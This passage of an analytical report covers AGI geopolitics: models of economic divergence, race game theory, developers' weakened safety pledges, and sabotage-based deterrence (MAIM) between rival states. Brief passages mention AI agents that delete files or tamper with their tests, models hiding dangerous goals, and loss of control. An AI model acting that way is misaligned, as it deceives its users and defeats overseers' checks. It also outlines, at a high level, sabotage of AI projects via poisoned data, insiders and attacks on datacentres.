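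The model tracks how far apart the two economies are in the quality of their AI (X), in how much work AI does across the economy, called deployment (Z), and in computing hardware (H). These gaps are logarithms. Zero means that the two sides are level, and each increase of 0.7 roughly doubles the leader's relative advantage. Once the initial head start is over, and if hardware is plentiful, the gaps in quality and deployment change like this:

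dX/dt = λx × X + β × Z

dZ/dt = ρ × X + λz × Z

λ and β have different meanings here than in Jones's equation for ideas. λx is negative if the follower tends to catch up in quality, for example by copying. At −0.14, half of the gap would close in about five years. λx is positive if having better AI helps the leader improve it faster, as in an intelligence explosion. λz is the equivalent for deployment, and Sytsma always makes it negative. β is how much the leader learns from using AI widely, and ρ is how much improving AI increases its use.

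A lead can grow even when λx and λz are both negative. A country that used AI in most of its hospitals could collect data that improved its medical AI, which would persuade more hospitals to use it. Sytsma calls this a development flywheel, and it makes the lead grow if:

βρ > λxλz

The left side is the strength of the flywheel, and the right side is that of the forces that close the gaps. The left side divided by the right is the factor by which the gap tends to change each time the effect goes round the loop. The lead grows if this factor is above one and fades if it is below one.

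If chips are scarce, the leader can't deploy more AI just because its AI is better. It first has to build more hardware, which it can pay for with its extra income. When λx is negative, the lead can still grow if:

βμ > λx(λh + μ)

Here μ measures how strongly an income lead increases hardware investment, and λh (which is negative) measures how quickly a hardware lead fades. Scarce chips therefore slow the leader without necessarily helping the follower, who has less money to buy them.

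Slow investment has a similar effect when hardware is plentiful. If factories and other ordinary capital take years to adjust, the income gap widens more slowly, which gives the follower more time to respond. Slow investment doesn't change whether the underlying lead grows.

Sytsma illustrates the model with several invented cases. In the "scaling wall" case, AI progress is easy to copy and the leader learns little from using AI. Both λx and λz are −0.25, β is 0.05 and ρ is 0.1, so the flywheel's strength is 0.005, compared with 0.0625 for the forces that close the gaps. In the "flywheel" case, copying is nearly as fast, with λx and λz at −0.2, but β and ρ are both 0.9. The flywheel's strength is then 0.81, about 20 times the 0.04 for the forces that close the gaps. The hardware condition also holds in this case, with 0.09 against 0.02.

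The next table shows how many times higher the leader's income per person is if it starts 10% ahead in quality, deployment and hardware. The figures come from the equations and assume that investment responds quickly.

| Years later | Scaling wall | Flywheel, scarce hardware | Flywheel, plentiful hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.21 | 1.21 | 1.21 |
| 1 | 1.17 | 1.29 | 1.47 |
| 3 | 1.12 | 1.47 | 4.7 |
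| 5 | 1.08 | 1.7 | About 550 |
| 10 | 1.03 | 3.2 | Too large to mean anything |
| 20 | 1.01 | About 240 | Too large to mean anything |

No real economy could get 550 times richer than its rival in five years. The model can produce this gap because, in it, catching up never gets easier as the gap widens, even though a follower that is far behind has more to copy. Sytsma acknowledges that if catching up did get easier, the gap would tend to become very large but finite instead of growing forever. Hardware would also become scarce long before the fifth year, so the middle column is more realistic than the last one.

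### What the simulations can and can't show

Nobody knows the true values of these numbers, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The head start lasted between three months and two years, and each run covered 20 years. In about 20% of runs, the two economies converged. In about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's, which means it grew about 26 percentage points faster every year. The remaining leads tended to grow too, but so slowly that the leader was on average about 30% richer after 20 years.

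A longer head start made extreme gaps more common. When investment responded quickly, 46% of runs with a three-month head start reached a 100-fold gap, compared with 62% of runs with a two-year head start. But the share of runs that converged stayed at about 20%. In this model, the feedbacks determine whether a lead grows, and the length of the head start affects how large it becomes.

An intelligence explosion was present in 96% of the runs that reached a 100-fold gap, and those runs took about ten years on average to get there. Most of the others depended on the leader reinvesting its income in hardware. Only two runs got there through the flywheel alone, because runs that started with a strong flywheel usually ran short of hardware.

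Most runs had to diverge because of the range Sytsma chose for λx. Sytsma drew it evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about 62% of the draws were positive. A positive λx produces an intelligence explosion and also guarantees that the lead grows, because λxλz is then negative and βρ can't be. The results therefore don't mean that AGI has a 50% chance of making one economy 100 times richer than another.

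The top of that range is a rough guess. Sytsma assumed that automating AI research would make software progress four times as fast, that half of this progress would count towards the quality of AI, and that a quarter of the extra lead would survive copying. Making progress four times as fast adds three times the current rate of 1.4, so the top of the range is 0.25 × 0.5 × 3 × 1.4, or about 0.5. If only an eighth of the extra lead survived copying, the top of the range would be about 0.26, and fewer than half of the draws would contain an intelligence explosion.

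Nearly 80% of the runs with an intelligence explosion reached a 100-fold gap. About 1,500 of the 4,000 runs should have had no intelligence explosion. More than half of those converged, and only 82, or about 5%, reached that gap. The model therefore gives little reason to expect one economy to dominate unless self-improving AI also gives its owner a lead that others can't erase by copying.

Sytsma also tested what the follower could do once the leader was five times as rich. In "full-stack denial", the follower restricts the leader's access to advanced computing and slows the expansion of its hardware. In "ecosystem containment", it uses technical standards, purchasing rules and similar measures to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. The table shows how often each policy prevented a 100-fold gap that would otherwise have occurred.

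| Policy | With an intelligence explosion | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Medium full-stack denial | 6% | 68% |
| Strong full-stack denial | 12% | 93% |
| Medium ecosystem containment | 1% | 15% |
| Strong ecosystem containment | 1% | 19% |

When there was an intelligence explosion, even strong denial usually delayed the 100-fold gap by only about a year. If the follower began much earlier, denial worked about a quarter of the time. The percentages without an explosion are less reliable because they come from only about 80 runs. It may also be unrealistic to expect a follower to impose such restrictions on a much richer rival. In the real world, the leader is restricting the follower, with the United States limiting China's access to chips.

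Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully, and suggests watching the feedbacks, such as how quickly each country is deploying AI and investing in hardware. This is sensible advice, but a follower that acts early can't be sure that the lead would have grown. In the model, AGI can replace human workers completely and does what its owners want. The model leaves out alliances and most trade, including cooperation between American AI companies and German factories, which Davidson expects to spread technology.

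### Why AGI might not bring power

Even a 100-fold lead in income doesn't automatically let a country control others. But in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner compares the arrival of superintelligence to the start of the atomic era and expects those who have it to "wield complete dominance over those who don't". A country with billions of automated scientists and engineers could in theory invent weapons its rivals couldn't defend against.

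A large technological lead has often brought less advantage than Aschenbrenner predicts. The United States had far better technology than its opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan, and still failed to get what it wanted. Most wars have limited aims, and the weaker side may be willing to suffer more for longer. These examples suggest that a modest lead in AGI wouldn't be enough to produce the advantage he predicts. They don't rule out his prediction, because superintelligence could produce a much larger gap than any modern army has had.

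CNAS lists five mechanisms through which AGI could change the balance of power between the United States and China. The most obvious is economic growth and productive capacity, since AGI could let a country make more ships, drones and consumer goods with the same number of people. CFR adds that the countries developing the best models won't necessarily gain the most economically, because the gains also depend on a country's labour market, public finances and social readiness, and on whether people who lose their jobs can still afford to buy what AI produces. A country that imported AGI could therefore do better than the one that invented it, if it used the technology more effectively.

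CNAS also considers influence over the global information environment. If most of the world got its news and advice from one country's AI systems, that country could shape what people believed about a war or an election. Other governments might respond by banning those systems or building their own. New military capabilities are the third mechanism. They could range from better planning to weapons nobody has thought of yet, but an army would still have to build and test them and train people to use them.

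The other two mechanisms could make the leader weaker. Large-scale misalignment or loss of control would probably do the most damage where AGI ran the most important systems, so the country that had deployed it most widely could suffer first. In RAND's flywheel, by contrast, wide deployment always helps the leader. AGI's downstream political effects could also hurt the leader. For example, a government that automated millions of jobs in a few years might gain a richer economy but lose the support of its voters. CNAS recommends programmes to cushion such effects in the United States and abroad.

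The value of an early lead will also depend on how long only one country has AGI. CNAS treats this period as a separate phase, between the phase when one country is close to AGI and the phase when both have it. It advises the United States to prepare to reverse-engineer or steal AGI if China gets it first. Copying it this way could shorten the period considerably, as long as the United States had enough chips to run the copy.

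## Whether racing makes developers take more risk

A developer that expects an early lead to bring lasting power has a reason to hurry, and it can save time by testing less or ignoring warning signs. Rivals may make these shortcuts more tempting, because a cautious developer could lose to a careless one. Research on this problem still usually starts from a small mathematical model from 2013, although later work has changed almost every part of it.

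### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first AI. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to μ. Each team also chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

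The parameter μ measures how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. If μ is 10, the teams are usually so far apart in capability that skipping precautions rarely changes who wins, but if μ is 0.1, the most reckless team nearly always wins.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, and everyone gets 0 in a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

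Suppose that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All the teams then choose the same safety level s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth es more to it than letting a rival win, so it gains εes/μ. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and its AI would now be more dangerous, so it also loses ε/n. The gain and the loss are equal when s = μ/(en). If every team chooses this s, or takes full precautions when μ/(en) is more than 1, the result is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

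If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses a safety level of s = x/(en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. Stronger teams therefore choose to be safer, and the most capable team wins.

If every team knows everything, the result depends on the gap Δ between the best two teams. To overtake the leader, the second team must set its safety more than Δ below the leader's safety s, so its AI would work with a probability just under s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. The two values are equal when s = Δ/e, which is therefore the most safety the leader can choose without giving the second team a reason to overtake.

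Averaging over all possible capabilities gives the chance of disaster. In the table, K stands for en − e + 1.

| What teams know | Chance of disaster if μ is small | Chance of disaster if μ is large |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 − μ/(en), if μ < en | 0 |
| Their own capability | 1 − (μ × n)/((n + 1)K), if μ < K | Kⁿ/((n + 1)μⁿ) |
| Everyone's capability | 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)), if μ < e | 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) + (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)μⁿ) |

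With μ = 2, the formulas give these results:

| What teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

### Why knowledge and extra teams can change the risk

In this example, teams take more risk when they know more. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks if it is weak, but a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. When everyone's capability is public, even a very strong leader cuts corners if the second team is close behind. With two teams and μ = 2, the gap is small enough for the leader to cut corners three-quarters of the time.

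For some values, disaster is less likely when teams know everyone's capability than when they know only their own. With two teams, e = 0.5 and μ = 1, the chance of disaster is 42% in the first case and 56% in the second. Teams that know no one's capability, including their own, are always at least as safe as either, but a real developer can't avoid knowing how good its models are.

Extra teams usually raise the risk. Each team is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by being careless, and the top two teams are likely to be closer in capability. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and μ is high, because then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win in a larger field. With e = 1 and μ = 10, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 1.3% to 0.5%. If the teams could see each other's capabilities, the same change would raise it from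 10% to 22%.

Real developers are somewhere in between. They can see each other's test scores, but not the best models their rivals use internally.

### Luck, shared danger and regulation

In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score always wins, even if its lead is tiny. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. If a state is ahead by d, its chance of beating its only rival is:

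1 / (1 + exp(−m × d))

Here m is how decisive a lead is. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning if m is 1, and a 98% chance if m is 20. When m is low, giving up safety improves a state's chances only slightly, so states have little reason to do it. More decisive races are therefore usually more dangerous. In the plotted example, public information is riskier than private information only when m is above 6, the level at which a lead of 0.2 wins about 77% of the time. The original warning about information therefore applies mainly to races that small leads decide.

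They illustrate this with the Cold War. The Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik in October 1957, and the United States, which had been treating its own satellite as a low priority, hurried to launch one within four months. Secrecy also sped up the missile race. American planners wrongly believed they were far behind, and by the time they learned the truth in 1961, the United States had built 40 long-range missiles to the Soviet Union's four. These cases show that both knowledge and ignorance of a rival's progress can speed up a race, though a few chosen cases can't confirm a model.

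The 2013 model also assumes that only the winner's safety matters. As the previous section explained, followers often catch up, which makes losing less bad and has roughly the same effect as lowering e. But a loser that catches up also has an AI that could cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that risk rises when the loser's precautions matter too, because each state bears the full burden of its own precautions while everyone shares the benefit.

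*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that when the same total resources are split among more companies, more goes to speed and less to safety. Above a critical number of companies, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions in which companies race despite expecting net harm.

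Their model also suggests that restricting computing power could backfire. Giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but with few competitors it can also make AGI safer, because the companies can do more safety work. With many competitors, extra resources make AGI more dangerous.

Developers also have reasons to hurry besides competition. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the desire to win from two other pressures, impatience for the benefits and the fact that others bear part of the harm from a disaster. A company without rivals could still go too fast because it wanted its profits soon.

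A regulator could limit the risk by setting a minimum safety level. If every team in the 2013 model had to choose a level of at least 0.8, the chance of disaster could never exceed 20%. Developers already face some rules. OpenAI has published a governance framework that explains how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Real regulators can't measure a developer's safety level directly, though, and a national law may not bind a foreign rival.

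### When competition rewards safety

In the 2013 model, safety only slows a team down, but some safety work makes a product better. A company is unlikely to keep paying for a programming agent that deletes its files or tampers with its tests. A developer with a more reliable agent can therefore win customers and spend the income on more research.

If the extra income makes up for half the speed a team loses through precautions, its score in the model becomes c − 0.5s. This halves the weight of precautions relative to capability, which has the same effect as doubling μ from 2 to 4. With five teams and e = 1, the risk falls from 60% to 20% if teams know no one's capability, from 67% to 33% if they know only their own, and from 67% to 45% if they know everyone's. If customers rewarded safety enough to make up for all the lost speed, competition would stop encouraging risk.

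But customers mostly reward safety they can see. They can't easily tell when a model that behaves well in use has dangerous hidden goals. They also have little reason to pay extra to prevent a disaster that would mostly harm other people. An AI that a developer uses only for its own research has no outside customers to reward safety.

A cautious competitor can still help. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, if one company convincingly commits to going slowly, its rivals slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. A government project that puts safety first could have a similar effect. Both effects depend on rivals believing the commitment and expecting it to last.

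### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

People often call the AI race a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. In a stag hunt, by contrast, each side prefers restraint if it expects the other to do the same. The name comes from a story about hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, but who might each leave to chase a hare.

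*A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), shows that the same race can be either. It defines AGI as a sharp break from existing AI. In its model, two countries each choose a normal or an accelerated programme, and exactly one builds AGI first. The winner gets A and the other gets B. If only one country accelerates, the other's chance of winning falls from 50% to x. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the extra danger.

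For example, let A = 10, B = 2 and x = 25%. If the danger is fairly small, with c = 1, the expected payoffs are as follows, with country 1's listed first:

| | Country 2 restrains itself | Country 2 accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1 restrains itself | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| Country 1 accelerates | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Country 1 gets 7 instead of 6 by accelerating if its rival holds back, and 5 instead of 3 if its rival accelerates. If the danger is greater, with c = 4, the game becomes a stag hunt:

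| | Country 2 restrains itself | Country 2 accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1 restrains itself | 6, 6 | 0, 4 |
| Country 1 accelerates | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Now each country still wants to accelerate if it expects the other to accelerate, but not if it expects the other to hold back. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is 2 in these examples, is greater than c, and a stag hunt when it is less than c.

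Even in the stag hunt, a country is better off holding back only if it thinks the chance that its rival will hold back is greater than (0.5 − x)(A − B)/c. This threshold is 50% when c is 4 and 80% when c is 2.5. Two governments could therefore agree that racing is a mistake and still both race because they don't trust each other enough. People also disagree about the size of c. The blog post *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, which disputes the argument that somebody else will build AGI if we don't, lets readers enter their own estimate of the chance of doom.

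Countries can also change their minds as AGI gets closer. Abraham and colleagues extend the game to many rounds. AGI might arrive in any round, and until it does, the countries earn ordinary returns from their existing AI. In the c = 1 example, if AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, restraint can last if it earns a country at least 0.11 more per round than accelerating alone would. If the chance is 50%, restraint has to earn at least 1 more. Restraint is therefore hardest to maintain when AGI seems close. A threat to accelerate in response can help, but only if each country can tell when the other has accelerated.

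*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a later RAND paper, is more pessimistic about repetition. In its basic game, the United States and China sabotage each other, even though cooperation would bring the most growth. Repeating the game makes the competition worse, as do powerful new weapons and the option of striking first. Cooperation becomes possible when the model includes shared risks that build up over time, such as misuse and misalignment.

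Both RAND papers begin with two similar countries, whereas *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) allows one to be ahead in a race to superintelligence. The countries are most likely to race when they are nearly level, because a small shortcut could decide who wins. If one is well ahead, it may prefer to pause, while the other speeds up because it sees no other way to win. Both choose to pause if they think losing control would be bad enough. Uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence also makes a pause more attractive. These results assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of researchers.

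### Seeing whether a rival has stopped

In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would also prefer that, but that it would be very hard to enforce. These are roughly the preferences of players in a stag hunt. But such statements are easy to make, and a company in a prisoner's dilemma would also like its rivals to pause.

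*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that weigh profit against risk and can stop development at any time but can't restart. A company that stops still earns money from the technology it already has. Once one has stopped, the other should continue only while further progress raises its profits at a faster rate than it adds risk. For example, it would continue if another month of development raised profits by 2% and carried a 1% chance of disaster, but not if the chance of disaster were 3%.

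If each company can immediately see when the other stops, both stop by the time the risk outweighs the gain, because the first to stop knows that its rival will notice and have no reason to continue. If they find out too slowly, both may keep going forever, which eventually makes disaster certain. If there is a delay and each company strongly suspects that the other will never stop, neither stops. Better monitoring usually helps, but with moderate trust it can also tempt each company to wait for the other to stop first.

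In the 2013 model, by contrast, information is often harmful because teams learn from it how close the race is. An inspector who confirmed that a company had stopped training, without revealing test results that show how good its models are, might reduce the risk from both problems.

### The case for racing

Some people accept that a race is dangerous but still think their side should try to win it. They argue that AGI will give its owner enormous power, so a safer or freer actor should build it first. Amodei and Sam Altman of OpenAI have both said that a more democratic world depends on democracies building AGI before authoritarian states do. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps argues instead that faster development could make relations between rival powers more stable.

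A lead could also give a developer more time to take precautions. The 2013 model partly supports this, since a leader whose rivals can see its capability chooses a safety level of Δ/e, where Δ is the size of its lead. With e = 1, a leader ahead by 0.2 accepts an 80% risk of disaster, while one ahead by 1 can take full precautions. But this assumes the lead already exists. If both sides speed up to gain a lead, they may reach dangerous AI sooner with the same gap between them.

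Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that racing isn't in anyone's interest, even the likely winner's. They define AGI as AI that at least matches the most competent humans in every cognitive field. They accept for the sake of argument that AGI is feasible soon and that controlling it could bring world domination. Their first objection to racing is that AGI carries several separate dangers. Solving alignment would address the danger of a misaligned AI taking over, but not the dangers of misuse, war, a series of disruptions that together cause a collapse, or a gradual transfer of power to AI.

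They also object that many of these problems need laws, negotiations and public debate, which a race doesn't speed up. They question the claim that faster AI progress helps safety research by giving researchers better systems to study. If AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of models before a more dangerous one replaces it. A test that reveals a dangerous model is also much less useful if competition prevents developers from stopping.

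They then question how much the winner would gain, because slightly better AI might not be enough for domination and a rival could steal the leader's model. They use payoff tables to show how these arguments change a country's choice. In the table for the pro-racing view, a country gets 4 by racing alone, 3 if neither races, 2 if both do and 0 if only its rival does. They lower the payoff from a mutual race to 1 because of the dangers, and the payoff from racing alone to 3 because domination is less likely.

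With these numbers, racing no longer does better when the rival holds back, since both choices give 3, but it still does better when the rival races, by 1 to 0. The table alone therefore doesn't show that racing is a mistake. The argument also depends on a country's restraint making its rival less likely to race. With these payoffs, restraint is the better choice if it cuts the chance that the rival races by more than a third, for example from 90% to below 60%. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against relying on their exact numbers, but the calculation shows how much the case for restraint depends on the rival's response.

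They think a rival would respond, because racing convinces others that they need to race too, and a country can discourage them with diplomacy or threats. They don't say what a country should do if its rival is certain to race. They consider that situation unrealistic, but it worries many supporters of racing. Those supporters also need to show that their own side would be safer. Each side might believe this about itself, and then both would race.

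### How people and companies have behaved

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested some of these ideas on people. Each participant raced against one other person for at least five rounds. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately, but increased their risk of a setback if they won or tied. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

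The researchers expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was higher, but found no significant difference between the 60% and 90% groups. Willingness to take risks in a separate test didn't predict unsafe play either. People were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had chosen it, and when they were behind. The researchers hadn't planned these analyses in advance, so another experiment should check the findings. The setback also affected only the player who had taken the risks, whereas an AI disaster could harm everyone.

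The clearest evidence from real developers is of changes in their promises. In April 2025, OpenAI said in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it might adjust its safety requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also said its safeguards would remain more protective. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause. The clause would let a careless rival influence OpenAI's standards, but it doesn't show that OpenAI has lowered them.

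Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped its commitment to pause development if a model's abilities outgrew the company's safety measures. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company replaced this commitment with more flexible responses, and that an executive said unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) said it was also drawing on more than two years' experience with the policy and wanted to make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

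This is direct evidence that competition can weaken a safety commitment, since the company itself cited competition as a reason. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic's models became more dangerous. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) provides for published risk reports and outside reviews, and has a separate appendix of commitments related to competitors. An outside review can find a problem the company missed, but unlike the old pledge, it doesn't oblige the company to stop.

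There is less evidence that rivals have caused developers to shorten their tests. The Decoder reports that OpenAI planned more automated testing to keep up with frequent model updates, with in-depth reviews as a supplement. But an automated test can be quicker without being less thorough, and a company might update its models often even without a rival. To show that competition had reduced testing, researchers would need to compare how long developers tested similar models when a rival was close behind and when none was.

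## Sabotage, deterrence and war between rival AGI states

A company that falls behind in a race can take more risks or give up. A government can also attack the project that is ahead, using anything from a bribed employee to a missile. Strategists call an attack preventive if it is meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, and pre-emptive if the attacker thinks the rival is about to strike.

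### Why a state might strike first

In his 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight when both sides would do better to agree on the likely outcome in advance and avoid the destruction. One of his answers is the commitment problem. A state that is about to become much stronger can promise not to exploit its strength, but nothing will force it to keep the promise, so its rival may prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning.

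Suppose a leader and a follower share an income of 100 a year for ten years. A war would cost each side 50 and give the winner all the income from then on. If they fight now, each has a 50% chance of winning, so each can expect 0.5 × 1,000 − 50, or 450. An even split would give each 500, so they would have no reason to fight if nothing were about to change.

Now suppose the leader will have AGI next year, which will cut the follower's chance of winning to 10%. The leader could then expect 760 from a war (0.9 × 900 − 50), so it would refuse any deal that left it with less. That leaves at most 140 for the follower. Even if the leader also gives up all of this year's income, the follower gets no more than 240 by staying at peace, so it does better by attacking now. The leader would promise an even split to prevent the attack, but both sides know it would break that promise a year later.

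The result depends on how far the balance of power shifts and how much a war would cost. If AGI cut the follower's chance of winning only to 40%, the follower could get up to 510 peacefully, and the two sides could make a deal. Below a one in three chance, no deal would be possible. But if a war cost each side 500, as a nuclear war might, the follower would expect to gain nothing by attacking, however weak it was about to become. Most arguments about preventive war over AGI are about the size of the shift or the cost of the war.

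Karl Mueller of RAND argues that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more here than what it can do, in the Perry World House volume that RAND co-published in September 2025. A government might attack to stop its rival from building a superweapon, even if the rival could never have built it. Beliefs about AGI's capabilities also divided participants in the crisis exercises in RAND's *Infinite Potential*.

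Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that a preventive war would happen. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see it, and an attack might not destroy the rival's programme. Both leading countries have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either starting a war over what looks like harmless research. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Rendall and colleagues think a state would be most likely to take such a risk if its rival's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion.

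China might also have little interest in stopping American progress. Mueller suggests that it could let American companies reach AGI first, steal the results and try to use them better. Bombing the laboratories would then be self-defeating. A state that already had AGI could also launch a preventive attack to keep its monopoly.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the temptation to attack rivals could encourage restraint. They expect that any major power would try to stop a rival from using AI to gain total dominance. A state considering such a bid should therefore expect sabotage, and might decide not to try. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return.

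The threatened actions form a ladder:

| Step | What the rival does |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Finds out what the project is doing and where |
| Covert sabotage | Uses insiders or hackers to spoil training data, models or chips |
| Open cyberattack | Disables a datacentre's cooling or power supply |
| Physical attack | Destroys datacentres |
| Wider hostilities | Threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI |

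The second step has a precedent in Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme. MAIM is closer to that operation than to nuclear deterrence, because under MAIM states threaten to stop a project before it is complete rather than to retaliate after an attack. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, argues that because of this difference the threat can work even if the victim never learns who carried out the sabotage.

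The plan only works if rival states can see each other's AI projects. At first, they would rely on spies. Later, they could let each other check where chips are and use AI to help inspect datacentres, without necessarily revealing everything inside.

The projects must also stay vulnerable. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the projects are vulnerable now, because a frontier datacentre contains billions of dollars' worth of hardware and is hard to put underground because it is so large and hot. Security at most laboratories is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Fixing these weaknesses would take so much time and money that a developer would fall behind. Hendrycks and colleagues want countries to avoid the most provocative kinds of protection, and to build datacentres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

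Finally, states need to know what would provoke an attack. The main threshold is what Hendrycks and colleagues call an intelligence recursion, in which AI does AI research fully autonomously. A huge fleet of AIs designing their successors without human help would be easy to recognise as one. But Anthropic's figures for Claude's share of its research suggest that companies are approaching the threshold gradually. A rival would have to decide whether a share of 60% or 90% was close enough to justify sabotage, using figures it might not trust.

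### Would the threat work?

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, from RAND's newsletter on the geopolitics of AGI, objects that intelligence about rival projects would be unreliable, that there is no obvious threshold for attack and that the resulting balance would be highly unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist under any strategy. They argue that without MAIM, frightened states would still consider attacking, but with fewer warnings and fewer milder options. This is partly convincing, but a policy that makes sabotage seem legitimate might encourage a government to act on poor intelligence when it would otherwise wait.

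David Abecassis, another critic, thinks a recursion could produce superintelligence in days or weeks, too fast for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections range from months to years, and that states could agree on earlier thresholds for responding if a recursion turned out to be too late. Training a model takes months, which supports the longer estimate. Rivals would still have to notice the recursion soon after it began.

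A harder problem is that the threat may not deter anyone. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND point out that a state loses its project whether it gives in to the threat or carries on and its rivals sabotage it. Suppose success is worth 100 to a state and sabotage stops four attempts out of five. Trying still has an expected value of 20, so the state should give up only if the drawbacks of trying outweigh that.

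Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage can be useful even if the targeted state continues its AI project. The state has to spend money on protection instead of research, and it reveals its intentions by refusing to negotiate. Its rivals can then take stronger action. So a determined state might be deterred only by the most severe steps on the escalation ladder, which carry the greatest danger of war.

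Hendrycks and Khoja also deny that deterrence requires exact thresholds. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no one seems willing to test how destructive it would have to be. But taking down a power grid is a deliberate act, whereas an AI company could cross an unclear threshold without meaning to, by giving its systems a little more responsibility each month.

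The conditions for MAIM might not last. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if AI projects became very hard to sabotage by covert or digital means, only the threat of missile attacks would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. In the long run, better algorithms may let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, leaving no obvious datacentre to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja intend MAIM to last only for some years, until states can move to arrangements they can verify better.

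### Could AGI disarm a nuclear power?

Nuclear weapons deter an attack only if enough of them would survive it to destroy the attacker's cities. Countries therefore hide some on submarines and on launchers that move by road. Hendrycks and colleagues, among others, fear that AI could find and destroy these weapons, or make a missile defence good enough to stop any that survived. A country with this ability could threaten a nuclear rival without fearing for its own cities. In the bargaining example, war would do less harm to one side, and that side would also be more likely to win.

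In the Perry World House volume, Fearon says he thinks this is very unlikely. An attacker would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried warheads at almost the same moment. Thousands of sensors, missiles and people would have to work as planned, and the attacker could never rehearse the whole operation against the real enemy.

Suppose a country has 12 submarines at sea and its rival has a 95% chance of destroying each one. If those chances are independent, the rival has only a 54% chance of destroying them all. At 99% each, it still has an 11% chance of missing at least one, and a single submarine can carry enough warheads to destroy many cities. The chances might not be independent, since a new sensor that could detect submarines anywhere in the ocean would expose all of them at once. But an undetected flaw in the sensor could also save several of them. The attacker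 couldn't confirm the 99% figure without starting a nuclear war.

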